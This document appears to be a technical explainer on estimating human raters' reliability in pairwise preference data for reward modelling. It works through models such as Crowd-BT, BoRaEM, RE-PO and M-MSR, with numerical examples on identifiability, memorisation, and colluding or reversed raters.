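Crowd-BT and the signed model both treat each label as a separate draw once the gap is fixed. The basic model in Gupta and Narayanan (2018), *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators*, has similar components but draws a single true preference for each pair, shared by all raters. A logistic formula based on the features of the two items gives the probability that each is truly preferred. Each rater then either reports the true preference or flips it, and each has their own fixed probability of flipping.

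Gupta and Narayanan's basic model gives the same probabilities as Crowd-BT if each pair has a single label. With several labels per pair, they differ. At a gap of zero, two perfect raters agree only half the time under Crowd-BT, but always agree under the basic model, because both report the same hidden preference. The basic model therefore doesn't solve the problem of close comparisons, even though it uses information about the items. Gupta and Narayanan also propose a version in which the probability of flipping depends on the pair.

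### Fitting rewards and reliability together

In models that use the gap, the analyst has to estimate the rewards as well as the raters' reliability. In the signed model, either is easy to estimate when the other is known. If we knew the rewards, we could find each rater's β with an ordinary logistic regression of their labels on the gaps. If we knew every β, we could find the rewards with a standard Bradley–Terry fit in which each gap is multiplied by the rater's β. The likelihood has a single maximum in each of these problems, but it can have several local maxima when we estimate the rewards and β together.

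The usual solution is to alternate between improving the rewards with the raters' reliability fixed and improving the reliability with the rewards fixed. Chen and colleagues fit Crowd-BT this way. Jin and colleagues alternate small gradient steps and prove that their method converges. According to Shejole and colleagues, Crowd-BT's original procedure needs gold comparisons to set the starting values of q. In their own tests, they started every rater's q at 0.7, and using a different starting value for all raters changed the results little on one large dataset.

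Hosseini and colleagues update the rewards and the trust coefficients at the same time. Their formula for the trust step shows how labels change a rater's score. Each label moves β in proportion to

(label − predicted probability) × gap

where the label is 1 if the rater chose the output with the higher estimated reward and 0 otherwise. Take a rater with a β of 0.5 and comparisons with a gap of 2, for which the model predicts a 73% chance of choosing the better output. A correct label pushes β up by 0.54 units, and a wrong one pushes it down by 1.46. The pushes balance if the rater is right 73% of the time. If the rater is guessing, the average push is −0.46, towards zero. If the rater is reversed, β keeps falling after it passes zero, until it is negative enough to match the labels.

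The formula measures raters against the current reward estimates rather than the true rewards. If those estimates rank the outputs in the wrong order, good raters lose trust and reversed raters gain it. Hosseini and colleagues also point out that the calculation describes only the average push when the rewards are held fixed. In real training, the rewards change at the same time and each step uses a small random batch of labels.

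### How BoRaEM works

Shejole and colleagues' algorithm, BoRaEM, fits the signed model by EM and replaces gradient steps with exact formulas. The logistic function normally rules this out, because it doesn't lead to equations that can be solved directly. BoRaEM uses a technique called Pólya–Gamma augmentation, which adds a hidden random number, ω, to each comparison. Averaging over all possible values of ω gives back exactly the logistic probability. For any fixed value of ω, however, the logarithm of the probability is a simple quadratic, apart from a constant:

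η/2 − ω × η²/2, where η = β × (reward of the chosen output − reward of the rejected output)

In the expectation step, BoRaEM replaces each ω with its average value under the current estimates:

κ = tanh(η/2) / (2η)

This is 0.25 when η is zero and falls to 0.12 when η is 4 or −4. The maximization step then holds every κ fixed and alternates between the trust coefficients and the rewards. If d is the reward of the chosen output minus the reward of the rejected one, a rater's new trust coefficient is

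β = (sum of d) / (2 × sum of κ × d²)

where both sums run over that rater's labels.

Suppose a rater has judged ten comparisons with a gap of 2 and chosen the better output in eight. Then d is +2 eight times and −2 twice, for a sum of 12. If the current β is 0.8, κ is 0.2075 for every comparison, and the new β is 12 / (2 × 8.3) = 0.72. If the rewards stayed the same, the next round would give 0.70 and later rounds would settle at 0.69, the value at which the signed model predicts eight correct answers out of ten.

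BoRaEM updates the rewards by solving a set of linear equations. Each output's new reward is a weighted average of the rewards of the outputs it faced, raised for each win and lowered for each loss. The weights are β² × κ, so a rater with a β of zero has no influence. A rater with a negative β lowers the reward of the output they chose. With the average reward fixed at zero, the equations have exactly one solution if comparisons by raters with nonzero β link all the outputs.

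BoRaEM also pulls each β slightly towards zero, which matters most for raters with few labels. With the default setting, the rater in the example would get 0.65 instead of 0.72. With 1,000 labels in the same proportions, the difference would almost disappear. Without this correction, a rater whose few labels all matched the estimated rewards would get a higher and higher β, because no finite value would fit best.

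Rewards start at zero and every β starts at 0.8. A working program has to update the rewards first, although the published pseudocode lists the trust update first. If trust were updated first, every d would be zero, the correction would set every β to zero, and no later update could change anything.

The exact formulas make the algorithm fast. On about 250,000 comparisons, BoRaEM took 7 seconds, compared with 83 seconds for a gradient-based fit of the same model.

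### What BoRaEM's theorem guarantees

Shejole and colleagues show that each round of BoRaEM increases the likelihood of the labels, and that the estimates converge to a stationary point, where small changes don't improve the likelihood to first order. This point may not be the best solution overall, and even the best solution could be far from the truth if there are few labels or the signed model is wrong.

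Their main theorem concerns the maximization step within a single round. The products of each rater's β and each output's reward form a table, with a row for each rater and a column for each output. Like the table of skills in the previous section, this table has rank one. Each comparison gives information about the difference between two entries in the same row, so the maximization step amounts to finding the rank-one table that best fits a list of target differences. Under certain conditions, the theorem guarantees that any solution that is the best in its neighbourhood is close to the best solution for that step.

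How close depends on how well a rank-one table can meet the targets. With small rewards, the targets require the chosen output to beat the rejected one by about 2 in every comparison, even when the rater was wrong. If two raters agree on one pair and disagree on another, no rank-one table can meet all four targets. The bound is zero only if the table meets the targets exactly, which almost never happens with real labels. Otherwise, the bound is the misfit multiplied by more than 400 and divided by a measure of the table's size.

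The conditions are also far from ordinary practice. The theorem assumes that all rewards lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so the largest possible gap is 0.2, at which even an ideal rater chooses the better output only 55% of the time. The program itself rescales the rewards after each round so that their typical size is 1, well outside this range.

Two of the other conditions are hard to satisfy together. The proof assumes that no rater's comparisons form a loop, such as A against B, B against C and C against A, so each rater must judge fewer distinct pairs than there are outputs. But the proof's constants also require the total number of comparisons to be more than a million times the number of raters multiplied by the number of outputs. The theorem therefore does little to explain how BoRaEM behaves on real data, and the evidence for using it comes from tests against known answers.

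### What unlimited data can determine

Even with unlimited labels and a perfect algorithm, the signed model's rewards and trust coefficients (β) cannot be fully determined. Labels depend only on β × gap, so their probabilities stay the same if we add the same number to every reward, or if we double every reward and halve every β. A trust coefficient is therefore meaningful only relative to other raters' coefficients. A rater with a coefficient of 0.5 is half as sensitive to gaps as a rater with a coefficient of 1.

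Analysts remove the ambiguity of scale by convention. BoRaEM fixes the typical size of the rewards, while Hosseini and colleagues divide every trust coefficient by the largest absolute value among them, so the most trusted rater has a coefficient of 1 or −1. Neither convention determines the overall sign, which still depends on an assumption about the raters. Crowd-BT also needs such an assumption, because its predictions stay the same if every reward changes sign and every q becomes 1 − q.

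Hosseini and colleagues prove that shift, scale and sign are the only ambiguities in the signed model if the data meet two conditions:

- **The outputs are connected.** It must be possible to get from any output to any other through a chain of comparisons, using only comparisons by raters whose β isn't zero.
- **The raters are connected.** Draw a link between two raters if they have judged the same comparison and its gap isn't zero. It must be possible to get from any rater to any other through these links, leaving out raters whose β is zero.

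An example with two raters and four outputs shows why this is enough. The last column gives the log-odds of choosing the first output, which equal β × gap in the signed model.

| Rater | Comparison | Share of labels for the first output | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A or B | 73% | 1.0 |
| 1 | B or C | 73% | 1.0 |
| 2 | B or C | 62% | 0.5 |
| 2 | C or D | 62% | 0.5 |

Both raters judged B against C, and the gap is the same for both, so rater 1's β must be twice rater 2's. If we set rater 1's β to 1, rater 2's is 0.5 and the gap between C and D is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1. The gaps from A to B and from B to C are also 1, so the rewards of A, B, C and D are 3, 2, 1 and 0, up to an added constant. The proof extends this argument to any number of raters by following the links from one rater to the next.

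If rater 2 instead judged only C against D, the outputs would still be connected but the raters would not. Rater 2's log-odds of 0.5 could then come from a β of 0.5 and a gap of 1, a β of 1 and a gap of 0.5, or a β of −0.5 and a gap of −1. The last would mean that D is better than C. Settling the sign of rater 1's β wouldn't settle the sign of rater 2's, because nothing connects the two.

If both raters instead judged A against B and C against D, and nobody compared A or B with C or D, the raters would be connected but the outputs would form two separate groups. The analyst could work out how sensitive one rater is relative to the other, and the gap within each pair up to the usual scale and sign. But adding 5 to the rewards of both C and D would leave every prediction unchanged, so the analyst couldn't tell whether C is better than A. Having a rater with a β of zero compare A with C wouldn't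 help, because that rater guesses at random whatever the gap.

The theorem assumes that the signed model is correct and that the percentages in the table are known exactly. In practice, a rater usually judges each pair only once, so an analyst has to estimate those percentages by pooling judgments across many pairs and raters.

The second condition is also stricter than necessary. Suppose rater 1 judges A against B and B against C, as before, while rater 2 judges only A against C and chooses A 73% of the time. The raters have no comparison in common, but their comparisons form a loop, which can replace a shared comparison. If rater 1's β is 1, the gap between A and C estimated from rater 1's labels is 2. Rater 2's log-odds of choosing A are 1, so rater 2's β is 0.5.

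## When each comparison is judged only once

A company that pays for 9,000 labels can collect three labels on each of 3,000 comparisons or one label on each of 9,000. With one label per comparison, no two raters judge the same comparison, so the company can't calculate raters' skill from how often they agree.

*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) points out that the EM algorithm for the Dawid–Skene model fails when each comparison has only one label. The algorithm usually starts from a majority vote. A single label is its own majority, so every rater always agrees with the majority and EM estimates that they are all perfect. If every rater instead starts at an accuracy of 0.7, the expectation step gives each label a 70% chance of being right, the maximization step averages these chances to 0.7, and the estimates never change. Accuracy can't be estimated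 from the labels unless something connects one comparison with another.

### A trained model in place of other raters

Khetan and colleagues make the connection with a machine-learning model. Their method, Model Bootstrapped EM, was designed for classifying images, but the same steps work for comparisons:

- Train a model on all the labels, including the wrong ones.
- Ask the model for its own verdict on every item, and take each rater's accuracy to be the share of their labels that match.
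- Use these accuracies to calculate how likely each possible answer is to be right, weight the training data accordingly, and train the model again.

In the experiments, two rounds were enough.

The model serves as a second rater that has judged every comparison. Suppose its judgments are right 90% of the time and its errors are unrelated to the raters' errors. A rater with an accuracy of 0.9 then agrees with it on 82% of comparisons, a rater with an accuracy of 0.8 agrees on 74%, and a rater who guesses agrees on 50%. These agreement rates understate the accuracy of the good raters but rank all three correctly.

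For this to work, the model must learn the general pattern without learning the mistakes. Khetan and colleagues say that it should have a small training error on correct labels and a large one on wrong labels. To guarantee this, their proof assumes fresh data in every round, so that the model is never used to judge a label it was trained on. With 100 raters and 95% confidence, the proof's conditions require at least 48,000 labels per rater. But in a test on 50,000 images with 100 simulated raters, about 500 labels per rater were enough to match a version of the method that was given the raters' true error rates.

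The same theory implies that, for a fixed number of labels, labeling each item once is best if raters are right at least 82.5% of the time. In the experiments, single labels were best at much lower accuracies too. Methods based on agreement need the opposite, several raters on the same comparison. But single labeling is best only if the model is a good substitute for the missing raters.

### How RE-PO scores raters

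*RE-PO* applies this idea to language models, with probabilities in place of yes-or-no verdicts. It assumes that every comparison has a noise-free preference and that each rater reports it correctly with a fixed probability, the rater's reliability, r. If p is the model's probability that the reported label is the noise-free preference, then

chance of seeing the reported label = p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − r)

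This is the Crowd-BT formula, with the reward gap between the two outputs coming from a language model. With DPO, an output's reward is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the frozen copy. The noise-free preference is itself drawn from the Bradley–Terry model, so even a rater with a reliability of 1 picks the worse output 27% of the time when the gap is 1.

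In the expectation step, RE-PO calculates the chance that each label is right:

c = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − r))

Suppose a rater has a reliability of 0.8 and reports a label that the model gives a probability of 0.3. Then c = 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14) = 0.63. This is above 0.5 because the rater's high reliability outweighs the model's low probability for the label. The rater's new reliability is the average of c over all of their labels.

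RE-PO also uses c to train the language model. Ordinary DPO pushes the model towards the reported label with a strength of 1 − p. Under RE-PO's loss, the strength is c − p. For three labels from the same rater, the numbers are:

| Model's probability for the label (p) | Chance that the label is right (c) | Push in ordinary DPO | Push in RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
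| 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.12 |

If these were the rater's only labels, the new reliability would be 0.59. The third label would have had the strongest influence in ordinary training, but it loses almost nine-tenths of that influence here.

Under the formula in *RE-PO*, a training step pushes the model away from the reported label only if the rater's estimated reliability is below 0.5. Above 0.5, c is always larger than p, so each step still pushes the model towards the reported label, however weakly. *RE-PO* describes training as turning towards the opposite preference when c is close to zero, but the formula doesn't support this for most raters.

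Averaging over a whole dataset after every training step would be slow, so the working version updates reliability from small batches. In the main experiments, the new reliability is 90% of the old value plus 10% of the rater's average c in the current batch, so older labels count for less over time. If a rater has one label in each batch, the estimate is about as precise as a plain average over 19 labels, even if the rater has given thousands.

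### What a perfectly calibrated model guarantees

RE-PO proves (Theorem 4.1) that repeating the reliability update converges to each rater's true reliability from any starting value between 0 and 1. The proof assumes unlimited labels and a perfectly calibrated model, meaning one whose probabilities equal the true preference probabilities. It also assumes that the model doesn't assign exactly 50% to every one of the rater's comparisons. Raters don't need to judge the same comparisons, because the update compares each rater only with the model.

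The proof uses the fact that, with the model's probabilities fixed, the average log-likelihood of a rater's labels has a single peak as r varies. The update leaves r unchanged only at that peak. When the model is calibrated, the update also leaves r unchanged at the rater's true reliability, so the peak is at the true reliability.

A simple case shows how much depends on calibration. Suppose that in every comparison the true probability of preferring the better output is 0.9. A rater with a reliability of 0.8 then chooses the better output 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). The update would settle at different values for different models:

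| Model's probability for the better output | Estimated reliability |
|---|---|
| 0.99 (overconfident) | 0.74 |
| 0.90 (calibrated) | 0.80 |
| 0.80 (underconfident) | 0.90 |
| 0.70 (very underconfident) | 1.00 |
| 0.10 (wrong way round) | 0.20 |

If the model is overconfident or mildly underconfident, all the estimates shift but the raters stay in the right order. If it is very underconfident, the estimates for all good raters reach the upper limit, so they can't be told apart. If it ranks the outputs backwards, good raters look like reversed ones. *RE-PO* acknowledges that a badly misaligned starting model could give high confidence to wrong labels, and its experiments start from models that already follow instructions well.

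The theorem covers only the reliability update. It assumes the language model already has the right preferences, which training is supposed to produce. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for how well models understand emotion, also fits rater reliability and item scores together, and it describes the resulting numbers as model estimates rather than independent measurements of accuracy.

### When the model memorises the labels

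In all five rows of that table, the model's probability does not depend on what the rater reported. But a model trained on a label may have memorised it, in which case its probability does depend on the label.

Suppose the model has memorised the whole dataset and gives every reported label a probability of 0.99. For a rater with a current reliability of 0.8, every c is 0.997, so the new reliability is 0.997. A rater who starts at 0.5 reaches 0.99 after one update and more than 0.999 after the next. The rater's true accuracy doesn't affect the result, so a rater who guessed every answer gets the same score as a careful one. Partial memorisation has a milder effect. If a model has memorised half the labels and predicts the correct answer for the other half, a guesser agrees with it 75% of the time and a perfect rater 100% of the time, a gap of 25 percentage points instead of 50.

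A better optimizer wouldn't solve this problem, because memorisation is the best fit to the data. Suppose the network is flexible enough to give any pair any gap. For a rater whose reliability r is above 0.5, the chance of seeing the reported label rises with p, so the fit is best when p is 1. The chance then equals r, so it is highest when r is also 1. Every label now has a probability of 1, the highest possible. A small number of trainable parameters or a short training run can prevent this by stopping the network from fitting each pair separately.

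Developers have seen reward models memorise their training data. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on the language model, says that performance collapsed when the reward model was trained on the same data a second time. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) finds that reward models preferentially memorise high-margin pairs, where one output is clearly preferred. If so, the model loses the most useful evidence about raters first, because a wrong label on an obvious pair is better evidence about a rater than one on a close pair.

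A second pass isn't always harmful. Luo and colleagues flipped 10% to 30% of the labels in a dataset and used a partly trained language model to find the flipped ones. After one pass through the data, 17% to 42% of the labels it flagged had really been flipped, depending on the flip rate. After two passes, 24% to 50% had. They trained the model with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added parameters and so probably leaves less room for memorising.

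The order of the calculations also matters. RE-PO calculates c for each batch before training on it, so the first pass uses a model that hasn't been trained on the labels it is used to evaluate, but later passes use one that has. An analyst can avoid this by splitting the data in half, training a separate model on each half, and using each model to score the raters on the other half. This comes close to the fresh data in the proof by Khetan and colleagues, but each model is trained on half as many labels.

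Splitting by label isn't enough if one rater supplied a large share of the data. The model can learn that rater's habits from one half and then score their labels in the other half favorably. Training the scoring model without any of that rater's labels prevents this, but it requires a separate model for each rater or group of raters.

### What a shared reward function can determine

Even without memorisation, the labels may have several equally good explanations. In the earlier example, rater 1 judged A against B and B against C, with log-odds of 1 each time, and rater 2 judged only C against D, with log-odds of 0.5. Rater 2's trust coefficient, β, could be positive or negative.

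Now suppose the outputs are solutions to a mathematics problem, and we know that reward is proportional to the number of correct steps. A has three correct steps, B two, C one and D none. If we set rater 1's β to 1, we can infer from rater 1's labels that each correct step is worth one unit of reward. The gap between C and D is therefore also 1, so rater 2's β must be 0.5. The restriction on the reward function lets us compare the two raters' β values even though they have no comparison in common.

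A neural network gives no such guarantee. It usually applies what it learns about A, B and C to D, but a flexible network could fit either explanation of rater 2's labels. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that their identifiability theorem requires overlap, which their experiments on simulated robots lack. A shared network still links the experts, because training on one expert's labels changes the rewards it assigns to behaviour that only another expert has judged. The paper calls this "an optimization mechanism, not an identifiability result".

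The starting point therefore affects which explanation training reaches. Hosseini and colleagues start with every reward at zero and every expert equally trusted, so the rewards first move in the direction the majority favors. If the network starts with large random rewards, the experts who happen to agree with those rewards gain trust first, whether or not those experts are right.

### Scoring a rater and scoring a label

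Luo and colleagues go further than RE-PO and give each label its own reliability, w, between 0 and 1. The formula for the probability of a label is the same, with w in place of r. If w is 1, the label matches the true preference; if w is 0, it is the opposite; and if w is 0.5, it gives no information about the true preference.

With a separate w for every label, the model can fit any dataset in many ways. The method therefore assumes that a label is reliable unless there is strong evidence against it, and adds a penalty for every w below 1. Labels that agree with the language model, or only mildly contradict it, keep a w of exactly 1, and w falls as the contradiction grows. The penalty stops growing once w is small enough, so w can reach 0 for a strongly contradicted label, and training then reverses that label.

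The limit given at the start applies whatever penalty is used. With even odds beforehand, the best verdict on a single label is wrong with probability 1 / (1 + e^gap). A method can find every flipped label among n comparisons only if the gaps are larger than about the natural logarithm of n, which is 9.2 for 10,000 comparisons. At that gap, an honest rater would choose the worse output about once in 10,000 tries. If a fixed share of the comparisons have gaps below a fixed value, the chance that any method finds exactly the flipped labels falls to zero as the dataset grows.

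A rater's reliability is much easier to estimate because it pools many labels. The table compares the two tasks when the rewards are known exactly, for a rater with a reliability of 0.8:

| Gap | Lowest error rate in judging one label | Standard error of the rater's reliability after 400 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.03 |
| 4 | 2% | 0.02 |

When the gap is 1, this rater chooses the better output 64% of the time. Over 400 labels, that share has a standard error of 0.024. Each change of 0.1 in reliability changes the share by 0.046, so the standard error of the estimated reliability is 0.024 / 0.46, or about 0.05.

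At a gap of 1, the analyst would know that about 80 of the 400 labels misreport the noise-free preference, but not which ones. Even when this rater picks the worse output, there is a 60% chance that the label faithfully reports a Bradley–Terry draw that favored that output. The best guess for every label is therefore that it is faithful.

Scoring raters assumes that each rater is equally reliable throughout, so it can't identify an afternoon when a good rater was tired. The standard errors in the table are also too small for real data, because the analyst has to estimate the rewards from the same labels.

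### Users who judge replies to their own prompts

Chatbot companies sometimes show a user two replies and ask which is better. Each user writes their own prompts, so nobody else judges the same pair, and the company can't insert gold comparisons or repeat a question. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes a way to estimate each user's attentiveness without a reward model.

The company generates the two replies with different models, one stronger than the other. An attentive user will choose the stronger model's reply more often, while a careless user will choose each about equally. If the win rate is the share of comparisons in which a fully attentive user would prefer the stronger model's reply, then

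share of choices for the stronger model = 0.5 + attentiveness × (win rate − 0.5)

If the stronger model's win rate is 0.74, a user who chooses it 62% of the time has an attentiveness of (0.62 − 0.5) / (0.74 − 0.5) = 0.5. The calculation doesn't use the prompts or the replies, so it involves no reward model that could memorise the labels.

The win rate has to come from another source. If a user chooses the stronger model 60% of the time, the win rate could be 0.6 and the user fully attentive, or the win rate could be 1 and the user's attentiveness only 0.2. Cai and Li assume that the win rate is known and the same for everyone, and suggest that experts estimate it from a few tens of comparisons. If the true win rate is 0.74, an estimate from 50 expert labels has a standard error of 0.06. An error of that size could put the estimated attentiveness of the user in the example anywhere between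 0.40 and 0.67. The error shifts all users' estimates in the same direction, so it matters little to a company that only wants to drop the least attentive fifth of users.

The small number of labels per user is a bigger problem. Cai and Li simulated 400 users with 50 labels each. If the stronger model's win rate is 0.74 and a user's true attentiveness is 0.5, an estimate from 50 labels has a standard error of 0.29. Pairing a strong model with a very weak one raises the win rate to 0.98 and reduces the standard error to 0.13. Cai and Li's EM algorithm also estimates how attentiveness varies across users and combines this with each user's record, which makes extreme estimates from a few labels less likely. They prove that the algorithm finds the true distribution of attentiveness as the numbers of users and of labels per user grow, provided the win rate is known and the assumed type of distribution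 is right.

Cai and Li tested the method only on simulated users, whose attentive choices came from a reward model. Real users ask different things. Someone who mostly asks easy questions may get about equally good replies from both models, so the win rate on their prompts is only 0.55. Even if they read every reply carefully, the method would estimate their attentiveness at 0.05 / 0.24, or about 0.2, and the company would probably discard their labels. Cai and Li suggest grouping users with similar prompts or including the prompts in the model. Their attentiveness scale also stops at zero, so a user who consistently picks the worse reply counts as careless, and the company loses labels it could have flipped.

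## What can be proved when raters are dishonest

Dishonest raters do the least damage when they reverse every label without consulting anyone. In the ideal weighted vote, an honest rater with an accuracy of 0.8 has a weight of 1.39 and a reversed rater with an accuracy of 0.2 has −1.39, so the two are equally informative. The analyst still has to identify the reversed raters.

### Which side is honest

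Suppose three raters each compare A with B many times. Raters 1 and 2 choose A 73% of the time, and rater 3 chooses it 27% of the time. In the signed model, two explanations fit equally well:

| | A is better | B is better |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of A minus reward of B | 1 | −1 |
| β of raters 1 and 2 | 1 | −1 |
| β of rater 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Predicted choices of A | 73%, 73%, 27% | 73%, 73%, 27% |

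The product β × gap is the same in both columns, so more data can't show which explanation is right. But a model trained on the wrong explanation learns to produce the outputs that honest raters like least.

Hosseini and colleagues rely on an honest majority to determine the sign. In their simulations, where all reliable and reversed raters were equally strong and gave equally many labels, their method returned the wrong sign once reversed raters were in the majority. When raters are unequal, an honest majority may not be enough. Suppose three honest raters have an accuracy of 0.6 and one reversed rater has an accuracy of 0.1, each judging the same number of comparisons. Only 47.5% of the labels are right, so a method that starts by weighting all raters equally will tend to move towards the wrong sign. The skills sum to −0.2, which also violates Bonald and Combes's assumption that the average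 skill is positive. A reversed rater who supplies a large share of the labels can have the same effect.

A few gold comparisons are a safer way to choose the sign. Suppose the group's combined verdicts are right 90% of the time under the correct sign and 10% of the time under the wrong one. If the company checks five gold comparisons and picks the sign that matches most of them, it will choose wrongly less than 1% of the time. The company can also use one trusted rater. If that rater has an accuracy of 0.7 and makes errors unrelated to the group's, they will agree with 66% of the group's verdicts under the correct sign and 34% under the wrong one, so 50 of their labels are enough to choose the right sign about 99% of the time. Scoring every rater against gold comparisons takes many more of them, because the company has to judge each rater separately.

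### How three colluders can outrank five honest raters

Colluding raters break conditional independence, and a correct sign doesn't repair that. Suppose five honest raters each have an accuracy of 0.8. Three colluders ignore the outputs, and all report the result of one shared coin toss for each comparison. The average products are then:

- 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for two honest raters;
- 1 for two colluders, who always agree;
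- 0 for an honest rater and a colluder, who agree half the time.

A spectral method computes the leading eigenvector of this matrix. With zeros on the diagonal, the honest group has an eigenvalue of 4 × 0.36 = 1.44, because each honest rater has four honest partners. The colluders have an eigenvalue of 2 × 1 = 2. The leading eigenvector therefore has an entry of 0.58 for each colluder and zero for each honest rater. Filling in the diagonal with values that match each group would raise the eigenvalues to 1.8 and 3, so the colluders' eigenvalue would still be larger.

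The Spectral Meta-Learner would give the colluders all the weight and be right 50% of the time. A majority vote of all eight raters, with ties broken at random, would be right 76% of the time, and a majority vote of the five honest raters would be right 94% of the time.

The one-coin Dawid–Skene model has the same problem. It can fit the labels by taking the true preference as the truth and the colluders as guessing, or by taking the colluders' coin as the truth and the honest raters as guessing. The second fit makes the observed labels about 2.6 times as probable per comparison because it accounts for the colluders' perfect agreement, so maximum likelihood favours the coin.

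The weaker the honest raters are, the fewer colluders it takes. In this kind of example, colluders outrank honest raters of skill b when

number of colluders − 1 > (number of honest raters − 1) × b²

With 100 honest raters, this takes 37 colluders if the honest raters' accuracy is 0.8, but only five if it is 0.6.

The three-rater formula can expose the collusion. If all errors were independent, a rater's estimated skill would be the same whichever two other raters the analyst used to calculate it. Here the answers conflict:

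| Rater being scored | Estimate using two honest raters | Estimate using two colluders |
|---|---|---|
| Honest rater | 0.6 | 0 |
| Colluder | 0 | 1 |

Using one honest rater and one colluder gives zero divided by zero, which in real data would be an erratic ratio of two small numbers. The conflict between the two groups' estimates shows that some raters' errors are related, but not which group to believe. Each group's estimates are internally consistent, so choosing between the groups requires a further assumption.

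### What an honest majority guarantees

Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, make collusion part of the agreement formula. In terms of skill, their formula is

m₁₂ = b₁ × b₂ + 4c₁₂

where c₁₂ is the covariance of the two raters' chances of making an error across comparisons. It is positive if they tend to be wrong on the same ones. Each colluder in the example is certain to be right on half the comparisons and certain to be wrong on the other half, so c₁₂ is 0.25 for two colluders. Their skills are zero, and the formula gives 0 + 4 × 0.25 = 1, as it should.

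With eight raters, the analyst has 28 average products but 36 unknowns (eight skills and 28 covariances), so many solutions fit. Kleindessner and Awasthi narrow them down by assuming that at least n/2 + 2 of the n raters are honest, which means that honest raters outnumber the rest by at least four. An honest rater here must be right more than half the time and equally accurate on every comparison. This makes every covariance that involves an honest rater zero. The remaining raters can make any errors and coordinate them perfectly.

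The margin matters because two groups of that size always have at least four raters in common. Suppose two solutions fit the data, each with its own list of honest raters. The three-rater formula gives any three raters on both lists the same skills in both solutions. Every other rater's skill then follows from how often they agree with one of those three, so the two solutions must be identical. The theorem doesn't cover the earlier example, with five honest raters out of eight, because two such lists may share only two raters, and how often two raters agree determines only the product of their skills. When exactly half the raters are honest, Kleindessner and Awasthi construct a case in which the two halves can swap roles and still fit the same agreement rates, even though every rater is right more than half the time in both solutions.

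The algorithm works without the analyst knowing who is honest. It takes three raters, assumes that they are honest, calculates everyone's skills and covariances from them, and then counts the raters whose covariances are close to zero. Suppose there are eight honest raters and four colluders who copy the same coin flips. Eight raters pass the check if the algorithm starts from three honest raters, but only four pass if it starts from three colluders, which is too few to satisfy the assumption about how many raters are honest. In a large group, 35 randomly chosen trios are enough for a 99% chance that at least one trio is entirely honest.

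The guarantee for limited data is weak. Its bound on the error in a rater's estimated accuracy is proportional to the fourth root of the error in the agreement rates, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of shared comparisons. Halving the bound therefore takes 256 times as many shared comparisons, compared with four times as many for Triangular Estimation when all errors are independent. The actual error may be much smaller than the bound.

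The theorem also doesn't cover colluders who look at the honest raters' answers before choosing their own, because it assumes that each rater's label depends only on the comparison. The strict definition of honesty is a bigger problem for pairwise comparisons. Honest raters make more mistakes when the gap is small, so their covariances aren't zero, and an honest group can fail the check.

### When few raters judge the same comparisons

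According to Ma and Olshevsky, Kleindessner and Awasthi's guarantee requires most raters to judge most of the tasks. Ma and Olshevsky's method, M-MSR, uses whichever pairs of raters judged some of the same tasks. It is meant to recover the honest raters' skills even though any average product that involves a dishonest rater may be corrupt.

M-MSR updates a rater's estimated skill by computing one value from each overlapping rater, which is the pair's average product divided by the other rater's current estimated skill. For example, if raters 1 and 2 have an average product of 0.36 and rater 2's estimated skill is 0.6, the value for rater 1 is 0.36 / 0.6 = 0.6. M-MSR discards the F highest and F lowest values and averages the rest. F is the largest number of dishonest raters that the analyst expects among any one rater's overlapping partners.

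If there are five honest raters and three colluders, and the other raters' skill estimates are already correct, an honest rater gets four values of 0.6 from the other honest raters and three values of zero from the colluders. Discarding the three highest and three lowest values leaves one 0.6, which is correct. But the method has to reach those estimates from an arbitrary starting point, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will when three of the eight raters collude.

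Ma and Olshevsky prove that M-MSR recovers the honest raters' skills if, for any two separate groups of raters, at least one group contains someone who overlaps with 2F + 1 or more raters outside it. They state that this condition is also necessary. It rules out groups that are nearly cut off from each other. If each member of a group has only a few partners outside it, the method may discard those partners' values as extreme, and the group's estimates then never come to agree with everyone else's.

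If the overlaps are random, the proportion of dishonest raters that the theorem allows is about

1 / (2 × ln(ln(number of raters)))

This percentage falls towards zero very slowly as the number of raters grows. The formula gives 26% for a thousand raters and 16% for ten billion, but it is based on a result about very large groups and may be inaccurate for small ones.

M-MSR uses only the sizes of the average products, not their signs, so it needs a separate step to decide which raters are reversed. It did better in experiments than the theorem suggests. Ma and Olshevsky added artificial adversaries to 17 real crowdsourcing datasets, and M-MSR did best on all but one, in which the ordinary raters seemed unreliable too. On some of the larger datasets, it tolerated corruption of nearly half the raters. Without the added adversaries, other methods were sometimes better.

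### When colluders outnumber honest raters on a comparison

Most labels can be wrong even when most raters are honest. Suppose 500 honest raters never make mistakes, and five of them judge each of 1,000 comparisons. Six dishonest raters judge all 1,000 and are always wrong. Almost 99% of the raters are honest, yet every comparison has six wrong labels and five right ones. *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) proves that both majority vote and an EM algorithm that starts from it get every comparison wrong here.

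The remedy is to penalise raters for taking part in disagreements. Whenever raters disagree on a comparison, the algorithm gives a penalty of 1 to one rater on each side, choosing these raters so that the penalties are spread as evenly as possible. Each comparison then goes to the side whose chosen rater has fewer penalties in total. In the example, the six dishonest raters share 1,000 penalties, or about 167 each. If the honest raters' assignments are well mixed, each honest rater gets two, so the honest side wins every comparison.

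Jagabathula and colleagues also bound the damage from raters who collude, see all the honest labels and have unlimited computing power. If honest raters are always right and every comparison has at least one honest label, k dishonest raters can spoil at most as many comparisons as the total number of penalties that the 2k most penalized honest raters would receive. With six dishonest raters and two penalties per honest rater, the bound is 12 × 2 = 24 comparisons out of 1,000. The bound rises if some honest raters make mistakes.

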